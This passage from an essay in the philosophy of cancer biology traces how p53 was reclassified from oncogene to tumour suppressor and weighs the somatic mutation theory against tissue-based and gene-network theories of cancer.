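| *ras*, E1A and mutant p53 | 165 |

Normal p53 almost abolished the effect of the mutant and cut by two-thirds the number of colonies that *ras* and E1A produced. But extra DNA might reduce the number of colonies in other ways, for example by competing with the other genes for the machinery that reads them. To check this, Finlay and colleagues repeated the test with a version of p53 that had the same control region but a shift in its code that kept the cell from making the protein. In three experiments, there were an average of 6 colonies with this version and about 7 without it, so the protein was responsible for the reduction. Giving *ras* a different control region also didn't change the result.

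The experimenters also made cell lines from thirteen of the colonies that grew despite the added normal p53 gene. All thirteen lines still had the gene, but ten made no detectable protein from it and the other three made abnormal forms. When the experimenters had added mutant p53 instead, all fifteen lines they checked made large amounts of the mutant protein. Transformed cells evidently grew better without working p53.

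Overproducing a protein in cells can slow their growth even when the protein has no protective role in the body. The review *p53: a tumor suppressor hiding in plain sight* says early caution about calling p53 a tumour suppressor was appropriate, because overproducing the proteins of some real oncogenes can also have misleading effects. The 1989 paper partly addresses this concern by showing that normal p53 reduced the number of colonies formed by fresh, untransformed rat cells by about 30 per cent at most, but cut the growth of transformed ones by 80 to 93 per cent.

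### How a damaged protector can act like an oncogene

The new result did not explain why adding a broken copy of p53 helped to transform the cell. If p53 protects against cancer, a broken copy should do nothing, and the cell's own normal copies should keep protecting it.

The explanation is that p53 molecules work in groups of four, and a faulty molecule can disable its group. Biologists call this a *dominant-negative* effect. Suppose that half of the p53 in a cell is faulty, that the molecules group at random, and that one faulty molecule disables a group. Only one group in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) will work. If nine-tenths of the p53 is faulty, only one group in ten thousand will. This would explain why the transformation experiments needed large amounts of the mutant protein.

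Loss of the normal protein's function did not explain every result. One line of mouse leukaemia cells made no p53, so it had no normal protein for a mutant to disable. In mice, these cells formed tumours that later shrank away. When Varda Rotter's group added mutant p53 to the cells in 1984, they formed lethal tumours instead. Finlay and colleagues called this the clearest contradiction of a simple loss of function, and Levine now says that many p53 mutants gain new activities as well as disabling the normal protein. The biologists of 1984 were therefore wrong about the normal gene but partly right that the mutant promotes cancer.

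The discovery also gave the original observation a new meaning. In 1979 the buildup of p53 in infected cells had looked like a consequence of infection or transformation. Finlay and colleagues proposed that T antigen disables p53 by binding it, so an infected cell could be full of p53 and still lack its protection. They were reasoning partly from the product of the retinoblastoma gene, whose loss leads to a childhood eye cancer. Biologists had recently found that T antigen also binds this protein, and T antigen needs both binding regions to transform cells.

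Blasimme and colleagues say that frameworks make biologists reinterpret old findings. The history of p53 is a good example of reinterpretation, but a colony count prompted it, with help from a comparison between two mechanisms.

### Evidence from tumours and mice

Other biologists reached the same conclusion by studying tumour DNA. Colorectal tumours often lack part of the short arm of chromosome 17. If losing a stretch of DNA benefits a tumour, that stretch probably contained something that held the tumour back. In 1989 Suzanne Baker, Bert Vogelstein and their colleagues traced these losses to the region containing the p53 gene and found mutations in the remaining copy. A cell with one copy missing and the other damaged has no normal p53. *Targeting the Oncogenic p53 Mutants in Colorectal Cancer and Other Solid Tumors* credits such findings and the experiments on normal p53 with changing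 biologists' minds about the gene.

This second route makes it less likely that p53's discovery as a cancer gene depended on the *ras* test. Geneticists comparing tumours with healthy tissue would probably have found the gene anyway, though it helped that others had already cloned it and mapped it to chromosome 17.

In 1992 Lawrence Donehower and colleagues reported on mice bred without a working p53 gene. The mice developed normally but were prone to spontaneous tumours. The experiment comes close to the ideal intervention on Woodward's account of causation, because it removed one gene and left the others alone. It also tested the gene's effect in whole animals, without giving any cell an artificially large amount of protein.

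### Did the framework cause the mistake?

The test with *ras* was much better at finding oncogenes than tumour suppressors. It adds a gene to a healthy cell and looks for cancer. An oncogene can produce colonies, but a tumour suppressor normally produces nothing, because its effect shows only when it is missing or when there is cancer to suppress. The mutant p53 clones did produce colonies, because they disabled the cell's normal p53, the real suppressor. Biologists took a positive result to mean that a gene was an oncogene, so they classified the clones as oncogenes.

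In 1969 Henry Harris at Oxford fused cancer cells with normal cells and found that some of the hybrids did not form tumours, as if something in the normal cells had suppressed the cancer. According to *A perspective on the early days of RAS research*, his group and others later showed that hybrids of mouse tumour cells and normal human cells could become cancerous again when they lost human chromosomes, which let biologists identify the chromosomes that carried the suppressors. Meanwhile, Alfred Knudson had inferred from the rates of retinoblastoma in children that the tumour needs two events. By 1973 he and David Comings had both proposed that these events knock out the two copies of a protective gene.

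Weinberg describes Harris and Knudson as dissidents who were barely heard amid the excitement about oncogenes. Harris told him in the early 1980s that the idea of dominant cancer genes was wrong and that people would regret joining the bandwagon. This history fits awkwardly with Blasimme and colleagues' view that oncogenes and tumour suppressors are parts of one framework. If the framework of 1984 already included suppressors, it did little to make biologists consider that p53 might be one. If it didn't, the idea that corrected the mistake about p53 came from the framework's critics, and it is odd to credit the oncogene paradigm with the result.

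There was also contrary evidence at the time. Rotter's leukaemia cells had become cancerous even though a virus had destroyed their p53 gene, which is hard to explain if cells need p53 to become cancerous. By 1987 researchers had found rearranged p53 genes in three of six human bone tumours. Weinberg suspects that the first results were "too satisfying to examine critically", at least for several years. The oncogene paradigm may well have contributed by making one interpretation of the colonies seem obvious. It still guided research, and a defender of frameworks can point out that this guidance produced the clones and the disagreement from which the right answer emerged. But a failed replication, an exchange of DNA and a sequence settled the question.

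### The fivefold rise in publications

Blasimme and colleagues also searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for "p53" in titles and abstracts. They divided the count by the number of cancer papers to allow for the growth of cancer research. The yearly rate rose almost fivefold after 1984. They take this as confirmation that the oncogene paradigm moved p53 "from the margin to the centre of the attention".

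The rise does suggest that 1984 mattered, but it has a simpler explanation than a framework. In 1984 biologists learned, or thought they had learned, that p53 can help make a cell cancerous. That gave cancer researchers a reason to study the protein more, whatever their framework. New clones also became available at about this time, which made many new experiments possible. Dividing by the number of all cancer papers doesn't correct for this, because gene cloning was changing the rest of cancer research as well. It would be better to compare p53 with other genes that biologists cloned in the early 1980s, including some that passed the *ras* test and some that failed.

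Searching for "p53" may exaggerate the rise, because the early literature used several names for the protein, including p50 and p48. None of the three 1979 discovery papers that Weinberg cites has "p53" in its title. One calls it a host protein, one a 54K tumour antigen and one a transformation-related antigen. The search finds such papers only if their abstracts use "p53", so part of the increase could come from biologists agreeing on a name.

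Researchers were already interested in p53 before 1984. Weinberg says that research on the protein "soon exploded" after 1980. In 1983 a workshop in Britain devoted entirely to p53 drew almost two dozen researchers whose laboratories were already making it a major subject. Much of the attraction was practical, because a protein found in many kinds of cancer might give the immune system a common target. Researchers could hope for that without having a view on whether p53 causes cancer.

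The later publications are even harder to fit to the argument. The publication rate rose again after biologists reclassified p53 as a tumour suppressor, and again after the knockout mice of 1992. Blasimme and colleagues count both developments as extensions of the oncogene paradigm. By their own account, then, a striking result or a new mouse model can increase the number of papers without a change of framework.

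### Cancer stem cells

The second half of their case concerns the hypothesis that some tumours depend on a minority of stem-like cells. This half is better evidence in one respect, because biologists had already cloned p53 and studied it intensively for two decades when the hypothesis took hold. A change in how they studied it is therefore less likely to be a side effect of having the gene for the first time. The hypothesis also had its own evidence before anyone applied it to p53, so a historian can date the framework separately from the interest in the gene.

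That evidence first came from leukaemia. Healthy blood comes from a hierarchy of cells with stem cells at the top, and biologists could tell the levels apart by the molecules on the cells' surfaces. In 1997 Dominique Bonnet and John Dick used these molecules to pick out cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia that resembled normal blood stem cells. They transplanted these cells into mice with immune systems too weak to reject human cells, and the mice developed leukaemia. The transplanted cells also produced more mature types, and they renewed themselves when Bonnet and Dick moved them from one mouse to the next.

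Solid tumours presented a related puzzle, because most of their cells are poor at starting a new tumour. Every cell may have a small chance of starting one, or only a special few may be able to. Sorting the cells helps to distinguish these possibilities. If all the cells have the same small chance, every sorted group should start tumours at about the same rate, but if only a few can do it, the ability should be concentrated in one group. In 2003 Muhammad Al-Hajj and colleagues sorted breast cancer cells by their surface markers and found the second pattern. Later that year another group used similar methods to isolate stem-like cells from brain tumours.

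In 2009 Angelo Cicalese and colleagues asked how breast cancer stem cells divide. A stem cell can divide asymmetrically, into one stem cell and one cell that goes on to specialise, or symmetrically, into two stem cells. Starting from one stem cell, ten rounds of symmetric division with no deaths produce 1,024 stem cells, while ten rounds of asymmetric division still leave only one.

Experimenters found that p53 shifts the balance in breast stem cells toward asymmetric division. Otherwise normal breast stem cells without p53 divided mostly symmetrically and kept multiplying. Breast cancer stem cells had almost no p53 activity, and when the experimenters restored it to ordinary levels, the cells lost most of their ability to renew themselves. The molecular steps between p53 and the type of division were still unknown.

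Blasimme and colleagues argue that nobody would have found this by filling in the known mechanism of p53, since nothing in that mechanism suggested looking at how stem cells divide. Until then, most work on p53 had used relatively specialised cancer cells. Linzer and Levine's 1979 paper, which described p53's binding to T antigen, supports their argument. It also reported large amounts of p53 in embryonal carcinoma cells, a stem-like kind of tumour cell. That association had been in print for thirty years. It became a reason to study how p53 affects stem-cell division once biologists came to think that stem cells matter in cancer, though they also needed methods for isolating the cells.

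### What counts as a cancer stem cell?

The term "cancer stem cell" has at least three meanings, and the experiments support some better than others. It can mean a cell that can start a new tumour in a mouse and renew itself there, the cell in which the patient's cancer began, or a cell that keeps the tumour going in the patient, survives treatment and causes the relapse.

Transplanting cells into mice tests the first meaning directly. It is weaker evidence about where the cancer began, because a mutation might give stem-like abilities to a cell that had already specialised. The cells Bonnet and Dick isolated also looked like normal blood stem cells, which gave them another reason to think that leukaemia starts in a primitive blood cell. But the resemblance could have developed later.

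Transplantation is also indirect evidence about relapse. The experimenter takes the cells out of the tumour, separates them from their neighbours and puts them into another species. The choice of mouse also matters. In an editorial on the breast cancer study, Dick pointed out that most earlier tests of solid tumours had used a strain with a less impaired immune system, in which human cells might have more difficulty growing. A cell that fails to start a tumour in one strain might succeed in another, so estimates of how rare cancer stem cells are depend partly on how well the mice accept human cells.

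Someone could therefore accept the mouse experiments and still doubt that stem-like cells cause most relapses. If ordinary tumour cells can turn into stem-like ones, for instance, a drug that kills the stem-like cells will hold the tumour back only until new ones replace them. Their role in relapse may also differ between leukaemia and breast cancer, or between two patients with breast cancer.

The finding about p53 doesn't depend on whether cancer stem cells explain relapse. A 2012 review by some of the researchers who did the 2009 experiments argued that p53 suppresses tumours partly by regulating stem cells, as well as by making damaged cells die or stop dividing. Levine, who approaches the subject through evolution, also includes effects on stem cells in his list of what p53 does. Sea anemones and flies have a single relative of p53, which protects the cells that make eggs and sperm.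 In his account, p53 took on the protection of other tissues when vertebrates evolved stem cells that renew those tissues throughout life.

### Guiding, selecting or explaining

The history of p53 gives reasonable support to the idea that frameworks guide research. The oncogene paradigm inspired the test that led biologists to suspect that p53 was a cancer gene, and the stem cell hypothesis led them to ask a question about p53 that they had rarely asked before. The second example is more persuasive because the framework came before the question and the gene was already well known.

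Research also depends on things other than frameworks in this sense, such as who happens to make a discovery. Levine thinks that work on p53 concentrates on cancer because its discoverers were studying cancer and the viruses that cause it, and almost everyone who followed them into the field was a cancer biologist. The oncogene paradigm had little to do with this bias toward cancer. p53 also responds to infection, starvation and other stresses, and it affects whether an embryo implants in the womb. If immunologists had discovered it while studying infectious disease, he says, the field would look quite different.

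The evidence that frameworks select which causes are relevant is much weaker. *Explanatory frameworks in molecular oncology* (Maugeri, Blasimme and Germain, 2013), a summary of a talk on the same case, says that frameworks set "selective and local criteria of causal relevance". But biologists in 1979 left p53 out of their explanations because they didn't know it was a cause, not because a framework led them to dismiss a known cause. Once they learned what happens to cells and mice without p53, it belonged in the explanation by the mechanist's own standard.

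The neglect of radiation under the regulatory view comes closer to a clear case of selection, since biologists knew that radiation causes cancer and still gave it little attention. But they probably disagreed with their successors about the facts, including how radiation causes cancer and how many cancers begin with a mutation, so this case isn't clear either.

The history of p53 contains no example of a framework in the explaining role. The best candidate is from 1989, when biologists were puzzled that adding a damaged copy of a protective gene did more harm than adding no copy. The framework that cancer results from changes in certain genes doesn't explain why. The explanation came from a detail of the mechanism, that p53 molecules work in groups of four.

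## Do rival theories of cancer explain facts that mutations alone do not?

By the time biologists understood p53, most took it for granted that cancer comes from damaged genes. The general form of this belief is the somatic mutation theory, which holds that cancer arises from mutations that body cells accumulate during life. Its critics point out that DNA sequencing has found many mutations in healthy tissue and very few in some tumours. In *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude that biologists should drop the theory, and they offer two alternatives. This dispute is a better test of explanatory frameworks than the quarter-neurons, because working biologists defend both sides.

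### Three accounts of how cancer starts

According to the somatic mutation theory, a tumour starts with one cell with mutations that let it divide when it shouldn't or survive when it should die. Its descendants inherit these mutations and acquire more. The idea goes back to the embryologist Theodor Boveri, who in 1914 traced cancer to changes in a cell's chromatin, the material of its chromosomes. The theory predicts that tumour cells will share driver mutations that healthy cells mostly lack, and that agents which damage DNA will cause cancer. It supports using drugs that block the product of a mutated gene, such as imatinib, which blocks an abnormal protein that drives one kind of leukaemia. The leukaemia can become resistant when a mutation changes that protein, and even Huang and colleagues accept that this is probably a case of mutation and selection.

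Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein defend the tissue organization field theory, which holds that all cells divide and move by default and that an organised tissue restrains them. On this theory, cancer begins when the restraint weakens, and mutations are mostly a consequence. Most common cancers arise in epithelium, the sheets of cells that line organs and form glands. Epithelium rests on a supporting tissue called stroma. The theory predicts that damage to the stroma alone can start a tumour and that healthy tissue can make cancer cells behave normally. It supports treatments that restore normal signals between a cell and its surroundings.

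The claim about defaults is a clear example of how a framework can change what needs explaining. Before Newton, people asked what keeps a moving object moving, and afterwards they asked what slows it down. Soto and Sonnenschein similarly want biologists to ask why other cells don't divide instead of why cancer cells do. But biologists can accept this change without rejecting the mutation theory. If cells divide whenever nothing restrains them, a mutation that stops a cell from responding to restraint will still make it divide.

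Sui Huang's account concerns the network of genes that switch one another on and off inside the cell. Suppose that genes A and B each switch the other off. If A is on, it keeps B off, which allows A to stay on. The opposite state, with B on and A off, is just as stable. A chemical signal that briefly forces B on will turn A off, and the cell will stay in this new state after the signal has gone, even though its DNA has not changed.

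Mathematicians call a stable state of this kind an *attractor*, because the network returns to it after small disturbances. In 1969 Stuart Kauffman proposed that each cell type is a different attractor of the same gene network, which would explain how liver and nerve cells stay different despite sharing the same DNA. A network of 20,000 genes has 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, and Huang argues that many more of them are stable than a healthy body uses. He thinks some of the unused attractors are cancers.

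Stress, inflammation or random fluctuation could push a cell into one of these states. A mutation could contribute by changing the network. For example, if a mutation stops A from switching B off, B stays on and keeps A off, so the first state disappears. Huang thinks that most mutations have a smaller effect, at most making it easier for a cell to slip from one state to another. His account predicts that very different mutations can produce similar cancers, that genetically identical cells can respond differently to a drug, and that a cancer cell can become normal with its mutations still in place. It supports using drugs that push immature cells to mature, though Huang and colleagues admit that these have had limited success.

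Of the three accounts, the attractor account comes closest to explaining cancer by a general principle. A few latent stable states would explain why so many different kinds of damage lead to such similar cells, which a list of mutations doesn't explain, but this is still a hypothesis. One could describe any cell that stays abnormal as being in a "cancer attractor". The label will explain more once someone works out from the network which abnormal states are stable and then finds tumour cells in them.

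### Driver mutations in healthy skin

The best-known evidence against the view that mutations alone cause cancer comes from eyelid skin. Surgeons sometimes remove drooping eyelid skin from older people, and its outer layer is normal. For *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) took 234 samples of this skin, each a few square millimetres at most, from four people aged 55 to 73. They sequenced 74 cancer genes in each sample about 500 times, enough to detect a mutation present in only one cell in a hundred.

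The researchers found 3,760 mutations in healthy skin. To identify driver mutations, which help cells multiply, they compared mutations that alter a gene's protein with silent ones, which leave it the same. The silent mutations show how often mutations arise by chance. If a gene has many more protein-altering mutations than this rate predicts, cells with those mutations must have outgrown their neighbours. Six genes passed this test, including p53 and three members of the NOTCH family, which helps regulate stem cells. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the cells carried a driver mutation, and about 20 per cent carried one in *NOTCH1* alone. Five square centimetres of this skin contained more *NOTCH1* mutations than sequencing had found in over 5,000 cancers.

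Later work supports the result. *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality* reports *NOTCH1* mutations in about 15 per cent of healthy skin cells from body donors and p53 mutations in about 5 per cent. According to the review *Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin and Their Potential Implications*, researchers have now found clones with cancer drivers in nearly all normal tissues. (A clone is a group of cells descended from one cell.)

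These findings refute the idea that a driver mutation by itself makes a cell cancerous. But the eyelid study also contains evidence for the mutation theory. Healthy cells had an average of 0.27 driver mutations each. By the same method, squamous cell carcinomas, the skin cancers whose mutations most resemble those in healthy skin, had about 2.7 per tumour, ten times as many, though the tumour estimate is rough (0.9 to 4.7). The kinds of mutation differed too. About 31 per cent of these carcinomas have a protein-altering point mutation in a gene called *CDKN2A*, but the 234 healthy samples contained only two such mutations in total.

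But the number of drivers cannot be the whole difference. If drivers occurred in cells independently at an average of 0.27 per cell, the proportion of cells with three or more would be 1 − e^(−0.27)(1 + 0.27 + 0.27²/2), or about 0.0027, which is roughly one cell in 375. If any three drivers were enough, healthy eyelids would contain many cancers. Martincorena and colleagues also found clones with two or three drivers that had not become malignant. So which genes are mutated, the cell's surroundings, or both must also matter.

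Clone sizes suggest that a cell's surroundings affect its growth. Clones with a p53 mutation covered 0.33 square millimetres on average, compared with 0.15 for clones with a harmless mutation. The difference is surprisingly small for cells that had once outgrown their neighbours, so something must have slowed them down early. Martincorena and colleagues suggest crowding and interactions with surrounding cells, which is roughly what the tissue theory would predict.

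The largest clones had mutations in *FGFR3*, a gene also mutated in many seborrhoeic keratoses, which are common skin growths that never turn malignant. So a "driver" mutation can make a clone grow without causing cancer, and the statistical test detects only the growth. Some of the surprise at finding "cancer-causing" mutations in healthy skin comes from confusing these two meanings of "driver".

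### Can cancer start without a driver?

A tumour with no driver mutation would be stronger evidence against the theory than healthy skin is, because it would show that cancer can arise without one. Huang and colleagues cite ependymoma, a tumour of the brain and spinal cord, and rhabdomyosarcoma, a tumour of muscle-like tissue. In some of these, sequencing has found few mutations or none that recur from patient to patient, although the tumours look alike. These cases are a problem for the theory, but they don't prove that the tumours have no drivers. Biologists recognise drivers largely by finding the same gene mutated in many patients, so they could easily miss one that is rare or that lies in a poorly understood stretch of DNA.

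Experiments with embryos give more direct evidence. Researchers produced teratocarcinomas, which are cancers of embryo-like cells, by grafting normal mouse embryos under the outer covering of the testis. Normal embryonic stem cells can also form such tumours when grafted into mice. In the 1970s Beatrice Mintz's group put teratocarcinoma cells into early mouse embryos. The embryos grew into cancer-free mice, and most of their organs contained descendants of the cancer cells.

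These experiments are strong evidence that being in the wrong place can be enough to cause this cancer. But Huang and colleagues describe the grafted stem cells only as "presumably" free of mutations. Embryonic cells also already divide quickly and can turn into almost any tissue, whereas a cell in the colon of a seventy-year-old can do neither as readily and may need mutations to do so.

### Changing the surroundings

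Mina Bissell's laboratory showed that human cancer cells can also behave normally. In *Reversion of the Malignant Phenotype of Human Breast Cells in Three-Dimensional Culture* (1997), Weaver, Petersen and colleagues grew breast tumour cells in a three-dimensional gel-like culture and added an antibody that blocks β1-integrin, a receptor through which cells sense the material around them. The cells formed small hollow structures like those of a healthy breast and stopped growing. An antibody that stimulates the same receptor had no such effect. Tumour cells treated with the blocking antibody also produced fewer and smaller tumours when injected into mice. Berkeley Lab has since offered a β1-integrin antibody for licensing as a possible treatment, an approach that fits the tissue theory.

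Weaver and colleagues concluded that in this model the tissue's behaviour is "dominant over the cellular genotype". The antibody did override whatever mutations the cells had, but the changes reversed when the experimenters separated the cells and removed the antibody. Healthy breast cells form these structures without an antibody, so something lasting still distinguished the tumour cells, and their mutations are the obvious candidate. Changing the signal changes how the cells behave, and changing the genes quite possibly does too.

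An experiment on rats supports the tissue theory more strongly. Rats injected with the carcinogen NMU develop mammary cancer, and biologists had assumed that NMU works by mutating the epithelial cells. To test this, the experimenters removed the epithelium from rats' mammary glands and left the stroma. They exposed some of the rats to NMU and exposed some epithelial cells to it in a dish. Then they put exposed and unexposed cells into both exposed and unexposed rats.

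| | Stroma not exposed | Stroma exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Epithelial cells not exposed** | no cancer | cancer |
| **Epithelial cells exposed** | no cancer | cancer |

Only exposure of the stroma affected whether tumours formed. The mutation supposed to cause the tumours, in the gene *Ha-ras-1*, also appeared in untreated animals and was missing from several of the tumours.

This is the kind of intervention that Woodward's account of causation requires, and the result is strong evidence against the assumption that NMU causes these cancers by mutating the epithelium. It doesn't show that the tumours arose without mutations, because some of the transplanted cells may already have had mutations that the damaged stroma allowed to take effect. The absence of one *ras* mutation from some tumours doesn't rule out other mutations. The conclusion also depends on NMU damaging cells about as much in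 a dish as in a rat, and an injection reaches far more of the animal than the stroma. In a related experiment, irradiated stroma turned unirradiated mammary cells into tumours, but those cells already had a p53 mutation.

### Air pollution and lung cancer

Biologists have long considered the possibility that tissue damage causes cells with existing mutations to form tumours. In classic experiments, researchers painted a mutagen on the skin of mice. The mice developed tumours only after repeated treatment with an irritant such as croton oil, which does not mutate DNA. Biologists call the first step *initiation* and the second *promotion*.

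In *Lung adenocarcinoma promotion by air pollutants*, Hill, Lim and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to lung cancer in people who have never smoked. Many of these cancers have a mutation in the gene *EGFR*, but sequencing had found no strong mark of an outside mutagen. They suspected that fine particles in polluted air promote cancers from cells that already have the mutation. They first compared regions within England, South Korea and Taiwan. Each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre was associated with about 0.6 more cases of *EGFR*-mutant lung cancer per 100,000 people in England, 0.7 in South Korea and 1.8 in Taiwan. Regional comparisons are weak evidence of cause, since people move and polluted places differ from cleaner ones in other ways.

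The mouse experiments are much stronger evidence. Hill and colleagues switched on a mutant human *EGFR* gene in a few lung cells, then gave the mice either particles or a harmless fluid for three weeks. Ten weeks after the gene was switched on, mice that had received particles had more early growths, and a larger dose produced a bigger increase. Their tumours had no more mutations than those of the other mice. When Hill and colleagues repeated the test in mice without working T cells, B cells or natural killer cells, the particles made no difference.

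They also worked out much of the mechanism. The particles draw in macrophages, immune cells that swallow foreign matter, and the lung releases interleukin-1β, a molecule that promotes inflammation. Lung cells with the *EGFR* mutation then take on features of the immature cells that repair injured lungs, which makes them more likely to form tumours. The Physician's Weekly conference report *Pathway from air pollution to lung cancer in non smokers identified* adds that blocking interleukin-1β inhibited this process, and that people who took an antibody against it in an earlier clinical trial developed fewer lung cancers.

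If pollution acts on existing mutations, healthy lungs should contain some. Hill and colleagues examined normal lung tissue from 295 people and found cancer-causing *EGFR* mutations in 18 per cent of samples and *KRAS* mutations in 53 per cent. Unlike the figures for skin, these are percentages of samples, not cells. esanum's *Pathway from air pollution to lung cancer in non-smokers identified* puts the frequency at about one cell in 600,000.

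### From "not sufficient" to "failed"

Huang and colleagues list ten kinds of "paradoxical" finding and end by arguing for "dropping" the somatic mutation theory. Many of the findings show that a driver mutation doesn't guarantee cancer, but it can still be a cause. In the 1984 experiments, neither *ras* nor mutant p53 transformed rat cells alone, and nobody concluded that genes played no part. Similarly, in the pollution study, the mutation produced some growths in mice by itself and more in mice that had also received particles.

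The evidence counts against some versions of the mutation theory but not others. Driver mutations in healthy skin refute the claim that one such mutation is enough to cause cancer, but biologists were already proposing in the 1950s that cancer takes several. The grafted embryos and perhaps some ependymomas count against the claim that every cancer needs a mutation. Nothing in the essay counts against the claim that mutations make a difference to most cancers. Huang and colleagues allow that mutations can "cause" cancer by making it easier for cells to enter a cancer attractor, though only in a "convoluted sense".

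They reply that a theory can accommodate anything if inflammation, stroma and immunity can be added to mutations whenever a problem arises, and they compare such additions to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. The complaint is fair when an addition only explains away an awkward fact. But the idea that air pollution promotes cancer from cells that are already mutant led to new predictions that could have failed. The particles might have had no effect on the mice, or might have worked by causing mutations, and healthy lungs might have had no mutant cells.

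Huang and colleagues identify one failed prediction about mutagens. In the classic account of tumour promotion, the mutation has to come before the irritant, yet mice also develop skin tumours when they get the irritant before the mutagen. Hill and colleagues likewise found more growths when mice received particles before the mutation was switched on. The order evidently matters less than biologists had thought, and the tissue must somehow retain the effects of earlier irritation. In both experiments, though, the animals had mutations.

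The anomalies also don't single out a replacement for the mutation theory. *The Warburg hypothesis and the emergence of the mitochondrial metabolic theory* cites tumours without mutations and driver mutations in healthy tissue as evidence that cancer begins with damage to mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. If the same facts fit a tissue theory, a network theory and a metabolic theory, each needs evidence of its own. The rat experiment provides some for the tissue theory, but the evidence for the network theory's cancer attractors is more indirect.

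Another objection to the mutation theory, made in *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* (Maimets, 2025), is that fifty years of genetic research have brought no major breakthrough in treatment. This is a reason to fund other approaches, but it is weak evidence about what causes cancer, because doctors can know exactly what caused a disease and still be unable to reverse it.

### Combining the theories

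Later papers that begin from the same facts tend to keep mutations in the explanation but change their role. Burr (2026), in *Epithelial and microenvironmental mosaicism under stress*, treats driver mutations in never-smokers' lungs as necessary but not sufficient for cancer, with stress on the tissue determining which mutant cells multiply. She adds that the surrounding cells can have important mutations too. For example, deleting one gene in the supporting cells can lead to tumours in epithelium where that gene is intact. She presents her account as an extension of the mutation theory.

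*How cancer arises* (Frank, 2025) proposes that early mutations free a cell from its specialised state, the cell then switches among programmes from other stages of development, and later mutations stabilise the useful results. In mice with a *Kras* mutation in their lungs, for example, losing p53 leaves too many cells in a state that normally occurs partway through injury repair. Polluted air pushes *EGFR*-mutant cells toward a similar state. This supports Huang's idea that different kinds of damage can lead to the same cell state, but in Frank's account a mutation releases the cell from its specialised state. He calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

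Philosophers had made the case for combining the theories much earlier. In 2007 Christophe Malaterre argued that the conflict between genetic and tissue-based research was mostly about where to look. In 2015 Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy argued that the two theories describe different and compatible routes to cancer. Soto and Sonnenschein disagree because they think the theories start from contradictory assumptions about what cells do by default.

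Chiapperino, Graber and Panese (2023) studied how researchers deal with rival theories of cancer in practice, through 34 interviews and observation at a Swiss cancer centre. A genomics expert called cancer a genetic disease, while immunologists doubted that mutations alone could explain it. They nevertheless worked together on a treatment that takes immune cells from a patient's tumour, selects those that best recognise its mutations, multiplies them and returns them to the patient. The treatment depends on both the mutations, which produce the abnormal proteins that the immune cells recognise, and an immune system that can respond. Chiapperino and colleagues conclude that the gap between the theories may be much narrower than talk of incommensurable views suggests. Such cooperation is what one would expect if the theories mainly guide research toward different parts of one process, though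 it doesn't prove that they are consistent.

A mechanist can also describe that process as a single mechanism. Machamer and colleagues' definition does not require all the parts to lie inside one cell. Particles, macrophages, interleukin-1β and a mutant lung cell are parts that act on one another in a certain order and together produce a tumour. William Bechtel similarly argues that cancer cells use the same basic machinery as healthy ones but control it differently, so an explanation has to include the control mechanisms. Huang and colleagues object that a chain of molecules leaves out how the parts and the whole of a tissue depend on each other. But mechanists can include feedback loops, and the one between p53 and MDM2 is a standard example.

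If a mechanism can extend from a gene to a lung to the air outside, somebody has to decide where it stops. The question being asked settles much of this, which leaves a framework less to select than it might seem. If we ask why one person got lung cancer when her neighbour in cleaner air, who also has a few mutant cells, did not, the answer may be pollution. If we ask why the tumour grew from this cell and not from the millions around it, which were exposed to the same air, the mutation is the better answer. A geneticist and a tissue biologist can agree on both answers and still disagree about which question matters more.

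Their frameworks do affect that choice. According to Huang and colleagues, most cancer researchers accepted the importance of the tissue around a tumour (the stroma) only in the 1990s, and have usually treated it as something that enables cancer rather than drives it. Huang and colleagues are critics of those researchers, but if they are right, a framework led researchers to treat a known cause as mere background for years. This is better evidence that frameworks affect the choice than anything in the history of p53. Experiments with stroma could also show that researchers were wrong to treat it as background.

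### What the hallmarks of cancer do

The most widely used general picture of cancer is a list of abilities, called "hallmarks", that cancers acquire. In 2000 Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed that most and perhaps all human cancers share six: they supply their own growth signals, do not respond to signals to stop growing, avoid cell death, divide without limit, obtain a blood supply, and invade other tissues. In 2011 they added altered energy use and escape from the immune system. They also named two conditions that help cells acquire the hallmarks, unstable DNA and inflammation, and proposed that healthy cells recruited by a tumour help produce the hallmarks too.

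The hallmarks organise mechanisms by what they achieve. Losing p53, for example, is one of the ways a cell can avoid death. The list can guide research, because a biologist who knows that a tumour has a blood supply can look for how it gets one. It can also make a question more precise. A seborrhoeic keratosis grows but doesn't invade, so whatever explains its growth can't fully explain cancer.

Some philosophers think the hallmarks also identify a real kind of thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cancer* (2019), Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that the abilities occur together because mutations in protective genes such as p53 allow cells to acquire them. The entry responds that similar mutations are common in skin cells that never cause disease, and that deciding where a mechanism "for cancer" begins and ends is partly a practical choice.

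Huang and colleagues are harsher. They regard the hallmarks as hooks on which to hang molecular details, and they note that the latest version of the list includes changes in cell state that need no mutation. They are right that the list leaves much unexplained. It doesn't explain why cancers have these abilities in particular, or how cells acquire, within a few years, anything as complicated as the ability to spread through the body. Still, "the tumour grew because it could supply its own growth signals" does explain something, since blocking those signals might have stopped it.

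DiFrisco (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, draws on evolutionary biology to argue that most hallmarks are normal processes working in the wrong setting. Bodies already have programmes for healing wounds, growing blood vessels and moving cells around in the embryo, so a cancer can reactivate these programmes without having to evolve them. Natural selection preserves them because animals can't reproduce without them, but it protects much less strongly against their misuse late in life. This account explains why cancers have these hallmarks, which the list leaves open, and it predicts that tumours will switch on genes normally active only before birth, as some do. Biologists still need the mechanism to explain which programme a particular tumour has reactivated and what switched it on.

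## What do population models of cancer explain that molecular detail does not?

A 70-year-old is far more likely to die of stomach cancer than a 35-year-old. Some tissues produce many more cancers than others, and tumours that shrink under treatment often grow back. These facts concern large numbers of people or cells, so nobody could work them out from the molecules in a single tumour. Researchers have explained them with mathematical models that leave out almost all molecular detail. A mechanist might reply that such models only summarise mechanisms biologists haven't found yet, which is more convincing for some models than for others.

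### Why the risk rises so steeply with age

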